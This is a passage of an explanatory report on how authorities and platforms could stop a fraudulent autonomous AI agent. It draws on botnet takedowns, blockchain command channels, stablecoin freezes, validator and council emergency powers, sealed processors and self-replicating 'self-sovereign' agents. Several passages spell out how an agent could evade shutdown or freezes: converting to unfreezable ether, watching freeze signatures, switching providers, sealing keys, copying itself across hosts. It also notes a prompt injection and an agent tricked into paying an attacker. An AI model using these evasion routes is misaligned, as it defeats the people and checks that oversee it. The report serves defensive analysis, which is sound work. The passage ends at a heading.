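Changing software on strangers' computers without permission is a crime in many countries, and good intentions aren't necessarily a defence. Police can ask a court for authority. In the United States, a rule in force since December 2016 lets one judge issue a warrant to search infected computers remotely in many districts. Investigators might otherwise have needed a warrant for each district. But a judge's authority doesn't extend to every country where a botnet has victims. In the Emotet case, American officials stressed that foreign police, not the FBI, had placed the replacement file on servers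 outside the United States.

A removal program is technically risky because nobody can test it on every kind of computer it will reach. If it made one machine in 10,000 unusable, it would disable 160 of the 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet, and one of those might be running equipment in a hospital. The owner wouldn't know whom to call. A sinkhole is safer because it only responds to computers that contact it and changes nothing on them, but it leaves them infected.

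The Emotet method works only on a program that installs whatever its command server sends, and the example agent has no such server. Someone could put a prompt injection on a web page to make the agent shut down, but the agent might ignore it, and an honest agent that read the same page might shut down.

### Names that no registrar controls

All these operations relied on someone who could reassign a domain name. Criminals have tried to avoid this dependence by putting domain names, server addresses or the botnet's orders on a blockchain.

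Namecoin, a blockchain launched in 2011, let people register names ending in .bit. No registrar could suspend these names, but ordinary lookup servers couldn't find them. Many users, and some malware, relied on OpenNIC, a volunteer project whose servers translated .bit names into numeric addresses. As malware spread, security companies blocklisted some of the volunteers' servers, and hosting companies threatened to shut down others. The volunteers couldn't remove individual names from Namecoin, so in 2019 they voted to stop translating .bit altogether. The names stayed on the blockchain, but most programs that had used OpenNIC to look them up could no longer find them, so honest owners of .bit names lost their visitors too.

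Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows computers, could recover from losing its command servers. Its bots would search the Bitcoin blockchain for a message from the operators giving a new address. In December 2021, Google took down servers and accounts that Glupteba used and sued two alleged operators. The botnet shrank sharply, but researchers found it growing again the following year.

Aeternum, which a seller began advertising in late 2025, puts the commands themselves on the Polygon blockchain. The operator writes a command into a smart contract, and every infected computer reads it from there. The Hacker News reports that the seller charged $200 for a ready-made copy and that a dollar's worth of Polygon's currency pays for 100 to 150 commands. Only the holder of the operator's key can change or remove a command.

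Even so, Aeternum depends on ordinary companies. The infected computers don't store the blockchain, so they read it through public gateways, which are servers that return data from a blockchain. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also saw one copy download files from GitHub and send stolen information through the messaging service Telegram. GitHub and Telegram can close the accounts involved. Aeternum's encryption was so weak that researchers could read its commands as soon as the bots could.

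The Kimwolf botnet shows how quickly operators can adapt. It consists mostly of cheap Android television boxes, some of which leave the factory with an unprotected remote-access feature switched on. Takedowns of its domain names disrupted it twice in December 2025. By 3 February 2026, Unit 42 had found a new version that looked up its command servers through the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. If that failed, it used a server whose location was hidden by the Tor network.

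On 19 March, the US Justice Department and foreign partners announced that they had seized command servers used by Kimwolf and three other botnets. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that the operation hit earlier versions of Kimwolf, and that a version using ENS had already been active for a month. It is unclear whether the same people built the ENS version.

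| Botnet | How bots found their orders | What defenders did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Generated domain names, later also other bots | Registered or blocked the names first | The author lost contact with most bots, but millions of computers stayed infected |
| Gameover Zeus | Other bots, with generated names as a backup | Took over both routes and seized servers | Defenders kept control, and Cryptolocker stopped working |
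| Emotet | Command servers | Seized the servers and sent an uninstaller | Returned after about ten months |
| Glupteba | Command servers, with Bitcoin as a backup | Took down servers and accounts, and sued | Shrank, then grew again |
| Kimwolf | Domain names, then ENS and Tor | Took down names, seized servers, arrested a suspect | A version using ENS appeared within about two months of the first takedowns |

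### What defenders can still reach

ENS protects the name, but the name still has to lead to a server that somebody hosts. Unit 42 found 22 Kimwolf servers that shared one cryptographic key, all in a single network in Saint Petersburg. The blockchain also makes each change of address public, so defenders who watch it learn of a new server as soon as the bots do and can complain to its host immediately.

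How much it helps to remove a command server depends on how quickly the host removes it and how quickly the operator replaces it. Suppose the host takes 48 hours to remove a server and the operator needs one hour to rent another and update the domain record. The botnet is then offline for one hour in every 49, or about 2% of the time. If the host took one hour, the botnet would be offline 50% of the time. If the host ignores complaints, the botnet stays online, so criminals look for such hosts.

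Gateways are another weak point. Kimwolf carried the addresses of five public ones and tried them in random order. If all five blocked lookups of that one ENS name, the bots would lose their main route without harming other users, but one working gateway would be enough to keep that route open. Unit 42 also found a sixth gateway, probably run by the botnet's operators. They wouldn't cooperate, but the gateway had an ordinary domain name and a rented server, which defenders could target in the usual way. Blocking public gateways completely would disrupt the many legitimate programs that use them. Unit 42 instead advises organisations to watch for devices that have no reason to contact Ethereum, such as television boxes.

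Owners and internet providers can act on the infected devices directly. Switching off the remote-access feature closes Kimwolf's main way in. But Conficker showed that millions of owners may never take such a simple step, and many owners of television boxes won't know the setting exists.

Police can also arrest the people who run a botnet. In May 2026, they arrested a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf, and Canada then extradited him to the United States. An arrest can stop an operator from issuing new orders or renting new servers, whatever kind of name the botnet uses. But an agent that rents its own servers no longer needs its operator, so arresting the operator might leave it running with nobody able to switch it off.

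The example agent's entry in the on-chain registry protects it in much the same way as ENS protects Kimwolf. If a registrar suspends the agent's domain, the agent can buy another for a few dollars and point the entry to a registration file at the new address. Customers who look it up in the registry will find it again, perhaps within minutes. The shop it cheated can also use the entry to find the new domain and send its evidence to the new registrar that day. But the new registrar will want to investigate for itself and, like the first, has no contractual duty to suspend a name over an undelivered catalogue.

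## Freezing an agent's money and using a blockchain's emergency powers

The example agent has to spend money to replace a suspended domain name. It keeps its money in a dollar stablecoin, and the company that issues the coin can freeze the balance within seconds of deciding to. If the agent held ether, Ethereum's own currency, no company could freeze it. The people who run a blockchain have sometimes overridden its normal rules to recover stolen money, but the best-known cases all involved tens of millions of dollars or more.

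### How an issuer freezes an address

A stablecoin is a smart contract that keeps a table of addresses and balances. To pay someone $100 in USDC, the coin issued by the company Circle, the agent signs a transaction instructing the contract to move 100 units from the agent's row to the recipient's. The contract first checks a blacklist and rejects the transfer if either address is on it. Circle adds an address by sending a transaction from an authorised key, so on Ethereum a freeze can take effect in the next block, about 12 seconds later.

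The token issuer doesn't need the agent's key to freeze the agent's money. A freeze also stops payments that the agent has signed but nobody has submitted yet, such as a USDC transfer left with its buyer sub-agent.

On Ethereum, the contract for Tether's coin, USDT, checks only whether the sender is frozen, so customers can still pay a frozen agent, and their money gets stuck. Tether can also destroy frozen coins and issue new ones to the victim. According to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), Tether has returned around $1.2 billion in past incidents, while Circle's contract has no function for destroying and reissuing frozen coins.

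Some targets have had warning of a freeze. Tether's procedure on Ethereum requires several signatures, and the first has often appeared as a public transaction before the others. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in 2025 that holders had used this gap to move about $78 million out of reach since 2017. An agent could constantly check these transactions for its own address and convert its balance within seconds. Tether could prevent this by collecting the signatures privately and submitting them together.

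### Who else can stop something on a blockchain

Many smart contracts have a pause function. Whoever holds a particular key can call it, and the contract then rejects some or all requests until someone lifts the pause. Pausing affects every user of the contract, so it is better suited to dealing with a bug in the contract than with one dishonest user.

Validators can also refuse an address's transactions. The number needed to block the address depends on the blockchain. On Sui, a transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, which is the money that validators and their backers have deposited. Validators with just over a third of the stake can therefore block an address by ignoring its transactions.

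Ethereum's validators take turns adding a block every 12 seconds. If 70% of them ignored the agent, its transaction would wait an average of 40 seconds (12 ÷ 0.3) for one of the others to have a turn. To keep the transaction out permanently, validators with more than half the stake would have to reject every block that contained it.

Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, a blockchain that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Its users elect a Security Council of 12 people, and any nine members can change the network's code immediately in an emergency.

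The most drastic option is a fork, in which developers publish new software that rewrites part of the chain's records. No vote can force anyone to install it. If enough people keep running the old software, two chains exist from then on.

| Power | Who uses it | Agreement needed | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin freeze | The issuer | The issuer's own signing rule, which may be a single key | One coin at one address |
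| Pause function | Whoever holds the contract's pause key | Whatever the contract specifies | Everyone's use of that contract |
| Refusing an address | Validators | Over a third of the stake on Sui; over half on Ethereum | All transactions from that address |
| Halting the chain | Validators | Over a third of the stake on Sui and chains like it | Everyone's transactions |
| Emergency change of code | Arbitrum's Security Council | 9 of 12 members | Almost anything on Arbitrum |
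| Fork | Everyone who runs the software | No fixed number | Anything, but only on the new chain |

In 2025, researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and found that 16 could already freeze accounts and another 19 could do so after minor changes. Most chains had no such function, but layer-2 networks are easier to override. L2BEAT, a site that tracks these networks, found that 79 of 83 gave users no time to withdraw before a code change took effect, according to Basis Desk. Issuers are also getting more control on chains that can't freeze their own currency. *Cardano’s CIP-0113 Adds Freeze and Seizure Controls to Tokens* (Jones, 2026) describes a standard that lets companies issue Cardano tokens they can freeze or seize, without a fork.

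### The DAO and Ethereum's split

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and raised about $150 million. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a bug to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. But the contract's rules held withdrawals in a separate account for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond.

The developers' first plan was for miners, who then did the work validators do now, to refuse any transaction that took money out of the DAO. Researchers found that anyone could send the miners long calculations that touched the DAO only at the end. A miner would have to run the whole calculation to discover that the transaction was forbidden, and would then collect no fee. An attacker could have used this to overload the network for free, so the developers dropped the plan. Refusing everything from a particular sender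 avoids this problem, because a validator can see the sender before running anything.

The developers then published a fork, which took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. It moved the DAO's ether to a new contract from which investors could withdraw their money. In an informal vote, holders of more than 85% of the participating ether supported the fork, though most holders didn't vote.

Some people refused the new software on principle and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic. The theft was never reversed on that chain, so the attacker kept the coins there, which were worth much less than ether. A fork to remove an agent's registry entry could also split the chain, leaving the entry intact on one of the two.

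### Sui and Cetus

Validators have acted much faster on chains with fewer of them. In October 2022, a thief exploited a bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains, to create 2 million BNB coins worth about $570 million. The 26 active validators of BNB Smart Chain stopped the chain within hours. About $100 million had already left, but the halt kept more than 80% of the money from escaping. It also prevented honest users from making payments until the chain restarted.

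Validators on the Sui blockchain blocked a thief's accounts while other users could still transact. On 22 May 2025, an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. Cetus paused its main contracts about half an hour after the theft began. Roughly two hours after the theft began, validators started to ignore transactions from the attacker's two accounts, and the freeze took effect once validators with a third of the stake had joined. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, puts the frozen amount at $162 million, or 73% of the total. The attacker had already sent most of the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it.

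Ignoring the accounts kept the money in place but couldn't return it, because only the attacker had the keys. Cetus therefore asked for a change to Sui's software. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, organised a stake-weighted vote among validators and excluded its own stake. The proposal would pass if validators with more than half of the stake voted yes or no and the yes votes outweighed the no votes. In principle, validators with just over 25% of the stake could have approved it, although more would have had to install the new software for it to work.

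Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended on 29 May, after the minimum of two days. The new software let one address act as each of the attacker's accounts for a single transaction, specified in advance. The money went to a wallet that required four of six signatures. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec held two keys each. The change was worded too narrowly for anyone to reuse it against another account, but validators could approve a similar change in future, and Jakobson quotes an investor worried about that precedent.

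### Arbitrum and KelpDAO

On 18 April 2026, a thief took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service for people who earn interest on ether. Part of it ended up on Arbitrum as 30,766 ether, worth $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*.

Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved the thief's ether. Arbitrum receives some of its transactions through an "inbox" contract on Ethereum. The council replaced this contract with a version that had one extra function, which could create a transaction that appeared to come from any address. It used the function to send the ether to a holding address, then restored the original contract. These steps were all part of one transaction, so they would either all happen or all fail, and nobody else could use the extra function before it was removed.

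The council acted at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 20 April, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. (The council's statement gives the date as 21 April, which it already was in Europe.) That was between 47 and 71 hours after the theft, depending on what time on Saturday the theft took place. The council secured 24% of the stolen money but could do nothing about assets on other chains.

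Two or three days would normally be far too slow, and the council succeeded only because the thief didn't move the ether over the weekend. The council spent part of that time on technical checks. Law enforcement had also given it information about the thief's identity, which probably made nine people more willing to sign. The council left the decision to release the money to a later vote by holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB. On Arbitrum's forum, several users welcomed the action but asked the council to publish rules for when it may do this again.

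### The Binance theft

The largest test of these powers came on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that they took most of it in about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026) reports that Tether had frozen nearly $1.57 billion by the next day and that Ripple, another issuer, had frozen about $200 million.

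Arbitrum's council used its April method again at 00:08 UTC, according to the Taiwanese report *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (品傳媒, 2026). That was about four hours after the theft began, compared with two or three days in April, presumably because the council already had working code. It secured 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, worth about $30 million at early November prices, or 1% of everything frozen.

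By 5 November, issuers and the council had stopped about 44% of the stolen money, according to figures from the tracing company Elliptic, cited by Basis Desk. The equivalent figure after the 2025 Bybit theft was about 3%. The Bybit thieves took mostly ether and closely related tokens, whereas much of Binance's loss was in stablecoins. Novaknown reports that the Binance hackers still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

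They also converted some of the rest. Elliptic had traced about $175 million into bitcoin by 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). One route was THORChain, a network that swaps currencies between blockchains. A bug stopped its swaps on 31 October, which interrupted the laundering. Its operators could have kept swaps halted, but on 3 November they voted to restart most of them despite warnings from the FBI, according to Basis Desk's *THORChain Resumes Swaps Amid North Korea Scrutiny* (2026).

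Returning frozen money takes much longer than freezing it. On 5 November, Binance asked ARB holders to release the frozen assets on Arbitrum. The proposal had to go through a discussion, a trial vote, a binding vote and a waiting period, which together take about 49 days. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports 160.6 million votes in favour by 2 December, above the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. The freeze took four hours, but Binance couldn't receive the money until at least 53 days later.

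For the other assets, Binance went to a court in Abu Dhabi, which ordered 18 companies to keep the stolen tokens locked, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions* (2026). Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that on 1 December the court gave holders six weeks to hand over the tokens.

| Case | Stolen | Stopped | Share | Time until the money was out of the thief's reach | Who acted |
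|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO (2016) | 3.6 million ether | All of it, on the new chain only | 100% | 33 days | Everyone who installed the fork |
| BNB Smart Chain (2022) | About $570 million | About $470 million | 82% | Hours | 26 validators |
| Cetus (2025) | $223 million | $162 million | 73% | About 2 hours | Sui's validators |
| KelpDAO (2026) | $292 million | $71 million | 24% | 47 to 71 hours | Arbitrum's council |
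| Binance (2026) | $6.43 billion | About $2.8 billion | 44% | About 40 minutes for most of it | Mainly Tether and Circle |

The fastest response didn't save the largest share of the money. The DAO's investors got everything back after a month because the contract had trapped the money, while the Binance hackers kept more than half because much of it was in currencies without an issuer that could freeze them. Speed mattered when the thief could still move the money and someone had the power to prevent it. Responders were fast where the code already gave a small group that power and the theft was obvious on the blockchain.

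### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Some contracts have no pause function, owner or upgrade key. Tornado Cash, a mixing service on Ethereum, consists mainly of such contracts. Its developers gave up their power to change the main contracts in 2020. Users each deposit the same amount, such as 10 ether, and can later withdraw that amount to a new address by giving a zero-knowledge proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which.

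In August 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash's addresses on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. This made it illegal for Americans to deal with the contracts at those addresses. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC held in the contracts, GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, and deposits fell sharply. By November, well over half of new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out Tornado Cash transactions. But other validators still accepted these transactions, so users usually waited only a minute or so longer.

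Six users sued the Treasury, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law the Treasury had relied on lets it block property in which foreigners have an interest. The court decided that contracts nobody can alter aren't property, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

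The ruling binds only some American courts and concerns one law, which Congress could change. It also doesn't protect contracts that someone still controls. If an agent registry has an upgrade key, as the one on Mantle appears to, the Treasury would have a stronger argument that the registry is somebody's property.

Governments have also prosecuted the people behind Tornado Cash. A New York jury convicted one developer, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two other charges. A conviction may deter others from publishing such code, but it can't stop a contract that its author no longer controls. Similarly, sanctions against an agent could make hosting companies, exchanges and stablecoin issuers refuse to deal with it, but they couldn't remove a contract it had published.

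### What a freeze would do to the example agent

Suppose the example agent has $1,000 in USDC and $50 in ether, which it uses for transaction fees. The shop it cheated reports it to the police, who persuade Circle to freeze the address on day 10. If the agent pays its model provider for each request, its next request fails, although its program keeps running until the prepaid server time ends.

The agent can still use the $50 in ether to put a new payment address in its registry entry, and Circle would need new evidence to freeze that address. The two sub-agents have their own addresses, so they keep whatever the agent sent them earlier unless someone traces those payments too.

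A careful agent would avoid a freeze by holding ether and buying stablecoins only when it has a bill to pay, but it would risk losing money if ether's price fell. According to Basis Desk, ether fell from $2,249 on 5 November 2026 to $1,704 on 1 December. An agent that moved $1,000 into ether on 5 November would have had about $758 by 1 December. An agent with thin profits might prefer the small risk of a freeze.

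The Binance freezes took only about 40 minutes because the victim was the world's largest exchange and billions of dollars were visibly moving to new addresses. A shop that is missing a $150 catalogue has a private dispute, and the payment looks like any other to the issuer. If issuers froze addresses on the word of one customer, dishonest customers could use freezes against honest agents. Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that even after the Binance theft, not all the frozen wallets belonged to the hackers. A short freeze that ends automatically unless the police confirm it would limit the harm from mistakes.

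A freeze also doesn't return the shop's $150. With USDT, Tether could destroy the frozen coins and issue replacements. With USDC, the shop would probably need a court order against the agent's operator, if anyone can find the operator.

A blockchain's emergency powers are even less likely to help in such a small case, but they could do more than freeze money. Arbitrum's council made a transaction appear to come from the thief's address. If an agent's registry entry were on Arbitrum, the council could use the same method to edit the entry or transfer it to someone else, which would delist the agent even if the registry had no delete function. Ethereum's main chain has no such council.

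### Stop functions in contracts that agents publish

An agent can also publish smart contracts that keep running after the agent is halted. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, give the example of an agent whose operator tells it to increase its holdings however it likes. The agent creates a pyramid scheme in a smart contract, which can keep attracting victims even if the agent is shut down. They recommend research into several safeguards, including stop functions in contracts that agents publish.

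A stop function is a pause function meant for harmful contracts. The contract lists the people who may call the function, and it stops accepting deposits once they do. It should still allow withdrawals, because otherwise stopping a pyramid scheme, for example, would trap its victims' money.

The number of people who must agree matters. Suppose three people hold keys, each can respond within an hour 80% of the time, and each has a 1% chance per year of having their key stolen. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

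| Keys needed | Chance of stopping the contract within an hour | Chance per year that thieves have enough keys to stop it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51% | One in a million |

Two of three is sensible for most contracts. A contract that holds no customers' money could use one of three, because a wrongful stop would do little damage.

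But the agent writes the contract, so the agent has to include the stop function. An honest operator can tell it to do so, and a company that provides tools for publishing contracts could add the function automatically. Marino and Juels acknowledge that an agent might build its own tools instead. It could also include a stop function but keep all the keys. Customers would have to refuse contracts that outsiders can't stop, just as they would have to refuse agents without a valid audit.

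A contract could also stop by default, for instance by refusing new deposits after 30 days unless two of the three key holders renewed it. Nobody would need to notice that the agent had gone wrong or disappeared, but honest customers would lose the service if the key holders forgot to renew. The agent would still have to agree to this rule when it published the contract.

Marino and Juels also suggest spending limits and wallets that require a human's signature. Two incidents they describe show how these could help. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000 in ether. A limit of $500 a day would have kept either loss to $500, as long as the wallet enforced it and the agent couldn't change it. These measures work well for an operator who wants to keep control, but they wouldn't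 restrain the example agent, which holds all its own keys and could move its money to a wallet without a limit.

Another of their ideas is reversible transactions. If every payment stayed reversible for three days, a shop that noticed the fraud within that time could ask for its money back. Someone would have to judge the request, and honest sellers would have to wait three days before they could rely on any payment. The agent could also insist on payment in a currency that doesn't allow reversals.

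The proposal most likely to affect the example agent is for stablecoin issuers to require proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint check in a phone app, before unusual payments. The agent can't remove this check because the issuer controls the coin's contract. But an issuer sees only addresses and amounts, and Marino and Juels note that it can be hard to tell whether a person or an agent is behind an address. The check would therefore also interrupt people making unusual but honest payments, and the agent could pay someone to approve its payments. Marino and Juels also warn that agents might learn to deceive people into approving payments without checking them.

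These are all suggestions for research, and Marino and Juels test none of them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) still lists unstoppable agents and rogue smart contracts among the field's open problems, along with the question of which defences would work.

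## Stopping the running program

Freezing the example agent's money leaves its program running until the next bill comes due. To halt the program sooner, someone has to take away something it needs to run.

### What an agent needs

The example agent's program is small and runs in a loop. It sends the model a description of the job and of what has happened so far. The model replies with a next step, such as writing an email or paying for a photo. The program carries out that step and sends back the result. The agent therefore needs a model, a processor, storage for its files and keys, a network connection and a way to pay.

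The table compares the example agent with one that runs an open model on a machine in someone's home. An open model is one whose developer has published the files for anyone to download.

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it from the example agent | Who can withdraw it from an agent with an open model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model provider | Nobody, once the files are on the machine |
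| Processor and storage | The hosting company | The machine's owner, or police who seize it |
| Network | The hosting company | The owner or the internet provider |
| Payment | The stablecoin's issuer, for that coin | Whoever pays the electricity and internet bills |

The model runs on the provider's computers, and every request must include a secret code that identifies the customer. If the provider cancels the code, the agent's next request fails. The agent's program keeps running and could still make a payment it had already scheduled, but it can't work out what to do next. Providers can also cut off large groups of customers. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

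Picking out one agent is harder. MJ Rathbun's operator had spread the agent's requests over several providers. An agent can also buy access through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which sells access to models for cryptocurrency (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, *Self-Sovereign Agent*, 2026). The model provider then sees the intermediary's account and has to ask which customer sent the requests. An agent that already has an account with a second provider can switch within seconds.

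The hosting company can switch off the example agent's server even if the agent has paid in advance. The agent could instead rent from a decentralised computing market, which matches people who have spare machines with customers who pay in cryptocurrency. The market owns no machines, so only the owner of a machine can switch off a program running there. If 200 owners offered suitable machines and 90% of them turned the agent away after seeing the shop's evidence, the agent could still choose among the other 20. But once the agent is switched off it can't rent anything, so a second copy, or a person with a backup, would have to make the move.

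When someone runs an open model at home, there is no model provider or hosting company that can shut it down. A model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card, with some loss of quality. The developer can't recall the files, but the machine's owner can still unplug it, so the victim has to find that person instead of a company.

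Chip makers have little direct control over chips they have sold. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and shouldn't have one. A chip maker has more influence over an agent that relies on the chip to authenticate it.

### Keys sealed inside a processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Allen and colleagues explain that it can assure people that a particular program produced a particular result and that outsiders can't see the program's data. They report that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks now come from systems that use trusted computing.

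An agent in a TEE can prove that nobody else has its key, through a process called attestation:

1. The processor loads the agent's program into the sealed area and computes a hash of it, which would change if anyone altered the program.
2. The program generates its private key inside the sealed area.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the agent's public key. It signs with a key of its own, which the chip maker has certified.
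4. A shop checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the published program.

If everything matches, the shop knows that the key belongs to a copy of that exact program. It also knows from the published code whether the program would ever reveal the key.

Sealing an agent can put it beyond its own operator's control. The operator of an ordinary agent can copy its key, edit its instructions or spend its money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that even the person who deployed a sealed agent can't extract its keys, inspect its state or sign in its place. If the program has no stop command, the operator can't add one later, because the altered program would have a different hash and the processor wouldn't give it the old program's keys. Even a cooperative hosting company can't copy the agent's memory in a form that is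 useful as evidence.

Whoever runs the machine can still switch off a sealed agent. Its encrypted files are then useless on another processor unless it has shared its keys with a second sealed copy. Without that copy, the agent permanently loses its identity and any money that only its key could move, whereas an ordinary agent can be restored from a backup.

The chip maker can tell verifiers to stop trusting reports from a certain chip or an outdated version of its software. The agent would keep running, but services that require attestation would refuse it, and any sealed copy that checks a new machine before sharing keys would not share them with the distrusted one. Distrusting a whole chip model would also affect its honest users, as happens when a browser maker drops a certificate authority.

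In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that the seal can also be broken. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access, which the hosting company has. Investigators might be able to recover an agent's keys this way, but a dishonest host could also steal an honest agent's keys or forge its reports.

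Attestation could also make agents easier to stop. A marketplace could admit only sealed agents whose published program obeys a stop order signed by, say, two of three named people. The hash would prove that the program included the stop command, and the operator couldn't quietly remove it afterwards.

### Agents built to outlast their operators

Qu and colleagues call an agent "self-sovereign" if it can fund itself and keep running without continuing human involvement. It must work without supervision, earn and spend its own money, and be able to move or copy itself between hosts and change its methods when conditions change. They arrange these four properties in levels.

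| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts and money from a sponsor | End the program or revoke its accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down its one running copy, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start new copies on other hosts | Remove copies faster than they appear |
| 4 | Also test and install changes to its own code and methods | Keep removing copies while their tactics change |

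The example agent is at Level 2 if its income covers its costs, which include model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and wasted attempts.

At Level 3, the outcome depends on two rates. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average, and hosts remove each copy after an average of five. The number of copies then halves about once a week. If the hosts take 20 days, it doubles about every two weeks. Even then, an agent that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because the first host may act before it has copied itself. With ten copies, the chance falls to about 0.1%. (This assumes that copying and removal happen at random and at constant rates.)

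These figures also assume the copies are independent, which may not be true. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share at least one wallet with their developer, since that lets the developer collect the profits. If all the copies pay their bills from that wallet, the developer can stop them by emptying it, and a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze it.

The nearest real example is Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024 in which agents run in TEEs, hold their own wallets and social media accounts, and issue digital tokens to raise money. Successful agents "breed" successors. Hu and Fangting summarise earlier observations that some agents survived and others died out under market pressure, some exploited quirks of the platforms they used, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. Exposure to social media was enough to make their stated views diverge.

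Spore.fun shows that people can assemble the parts, but not that the result can support itself for long. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects depend on one source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, and that a platform could cut off that income by changing its rules.

Qu and colleagues think fully self-sovereign agents could appear soon but say none exist yet. One reason they give is weak earning power. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work. That result is more than a year old and agents have improved greatly since, so it is a poor guide to what they could earn now. It is harder to tell whether the other problems Qu and colleagues mention are out of date, such as small errors that build up over a long job and changes an agent makes to itself that break something that used to work.

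They respond to the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents, arguing that central control can make these agents rarer but can't rule them out. That is probably true, but having fewer of them matters a lot to the people they would otherwise harm. Their definition also requires only that an agent be difficult for any one party to shut down alone, not that it be unstoppable.

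Hu and Fangting focus more on what happens when an owner dies or loses the keys. They compare an abandoned agent to a feral animal, which keeps the abilities people bred into it but has no owner to answer for it. They expect control to move to the edges of the system, where websites delist the agent and stablecoin issuers freeze its money. As a remedy, they propose a deliberately fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. They then look for ways to defeat it, ending with an agent that buys a false human identity and names that identity as its heir.

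### How long an agent lasts without income

An agent that has B dollars, spends c dollars a day and earns r dollars a day will run out of money in B ÷ (c − r) days if c is larger than r. Qu and colleagues cite one low-cost model that can be run as an agent for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. The table applies the formula to the example agent's $1,000 in USDC and $50 in ether. The third row assumes that the agent spends $1 a day on the server and uses the model for only one hour a day.

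| Situation | Money it can use | Net cost per day | Time until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All income ends | $1,050 | $24 | 44 days |
| Income falls to $16 a day | $1,050 | $8 | 131 days |
| All income ends, and the agent works one hour a day | $1,050 | About $2 | About 17 months |
| All income ends, and Circle freezes the USDC | $50 | $24 | 2 days |
| All income ends, and ten copies share the money | $1,050 | $240 | 4 days |

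Blocking an agent everywhere would therefore eventually make it run out of money, but this could take more than a year if the agent saved its money. Copies make an agent harder to remove but use up its money faster. Even a small income could cover an agent's costs. Qu and colleagues mention a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, or about $29 a day, which is slightly more than the cost assumed here.

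Hu and Fangting write that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but can't die, and that anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. This is true of a smart contract, because the chain keeps its code. The example agent's program is on a rented disk, which a hosting company will usually delete some time after the customer stops paying. If nobody has a backup, sending money to the agent's address after that won't revive it.

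An agent that runs on machines it has broken into pays no rent, so running out of money might not stop it.

### Whether models can copy themselves to other machines

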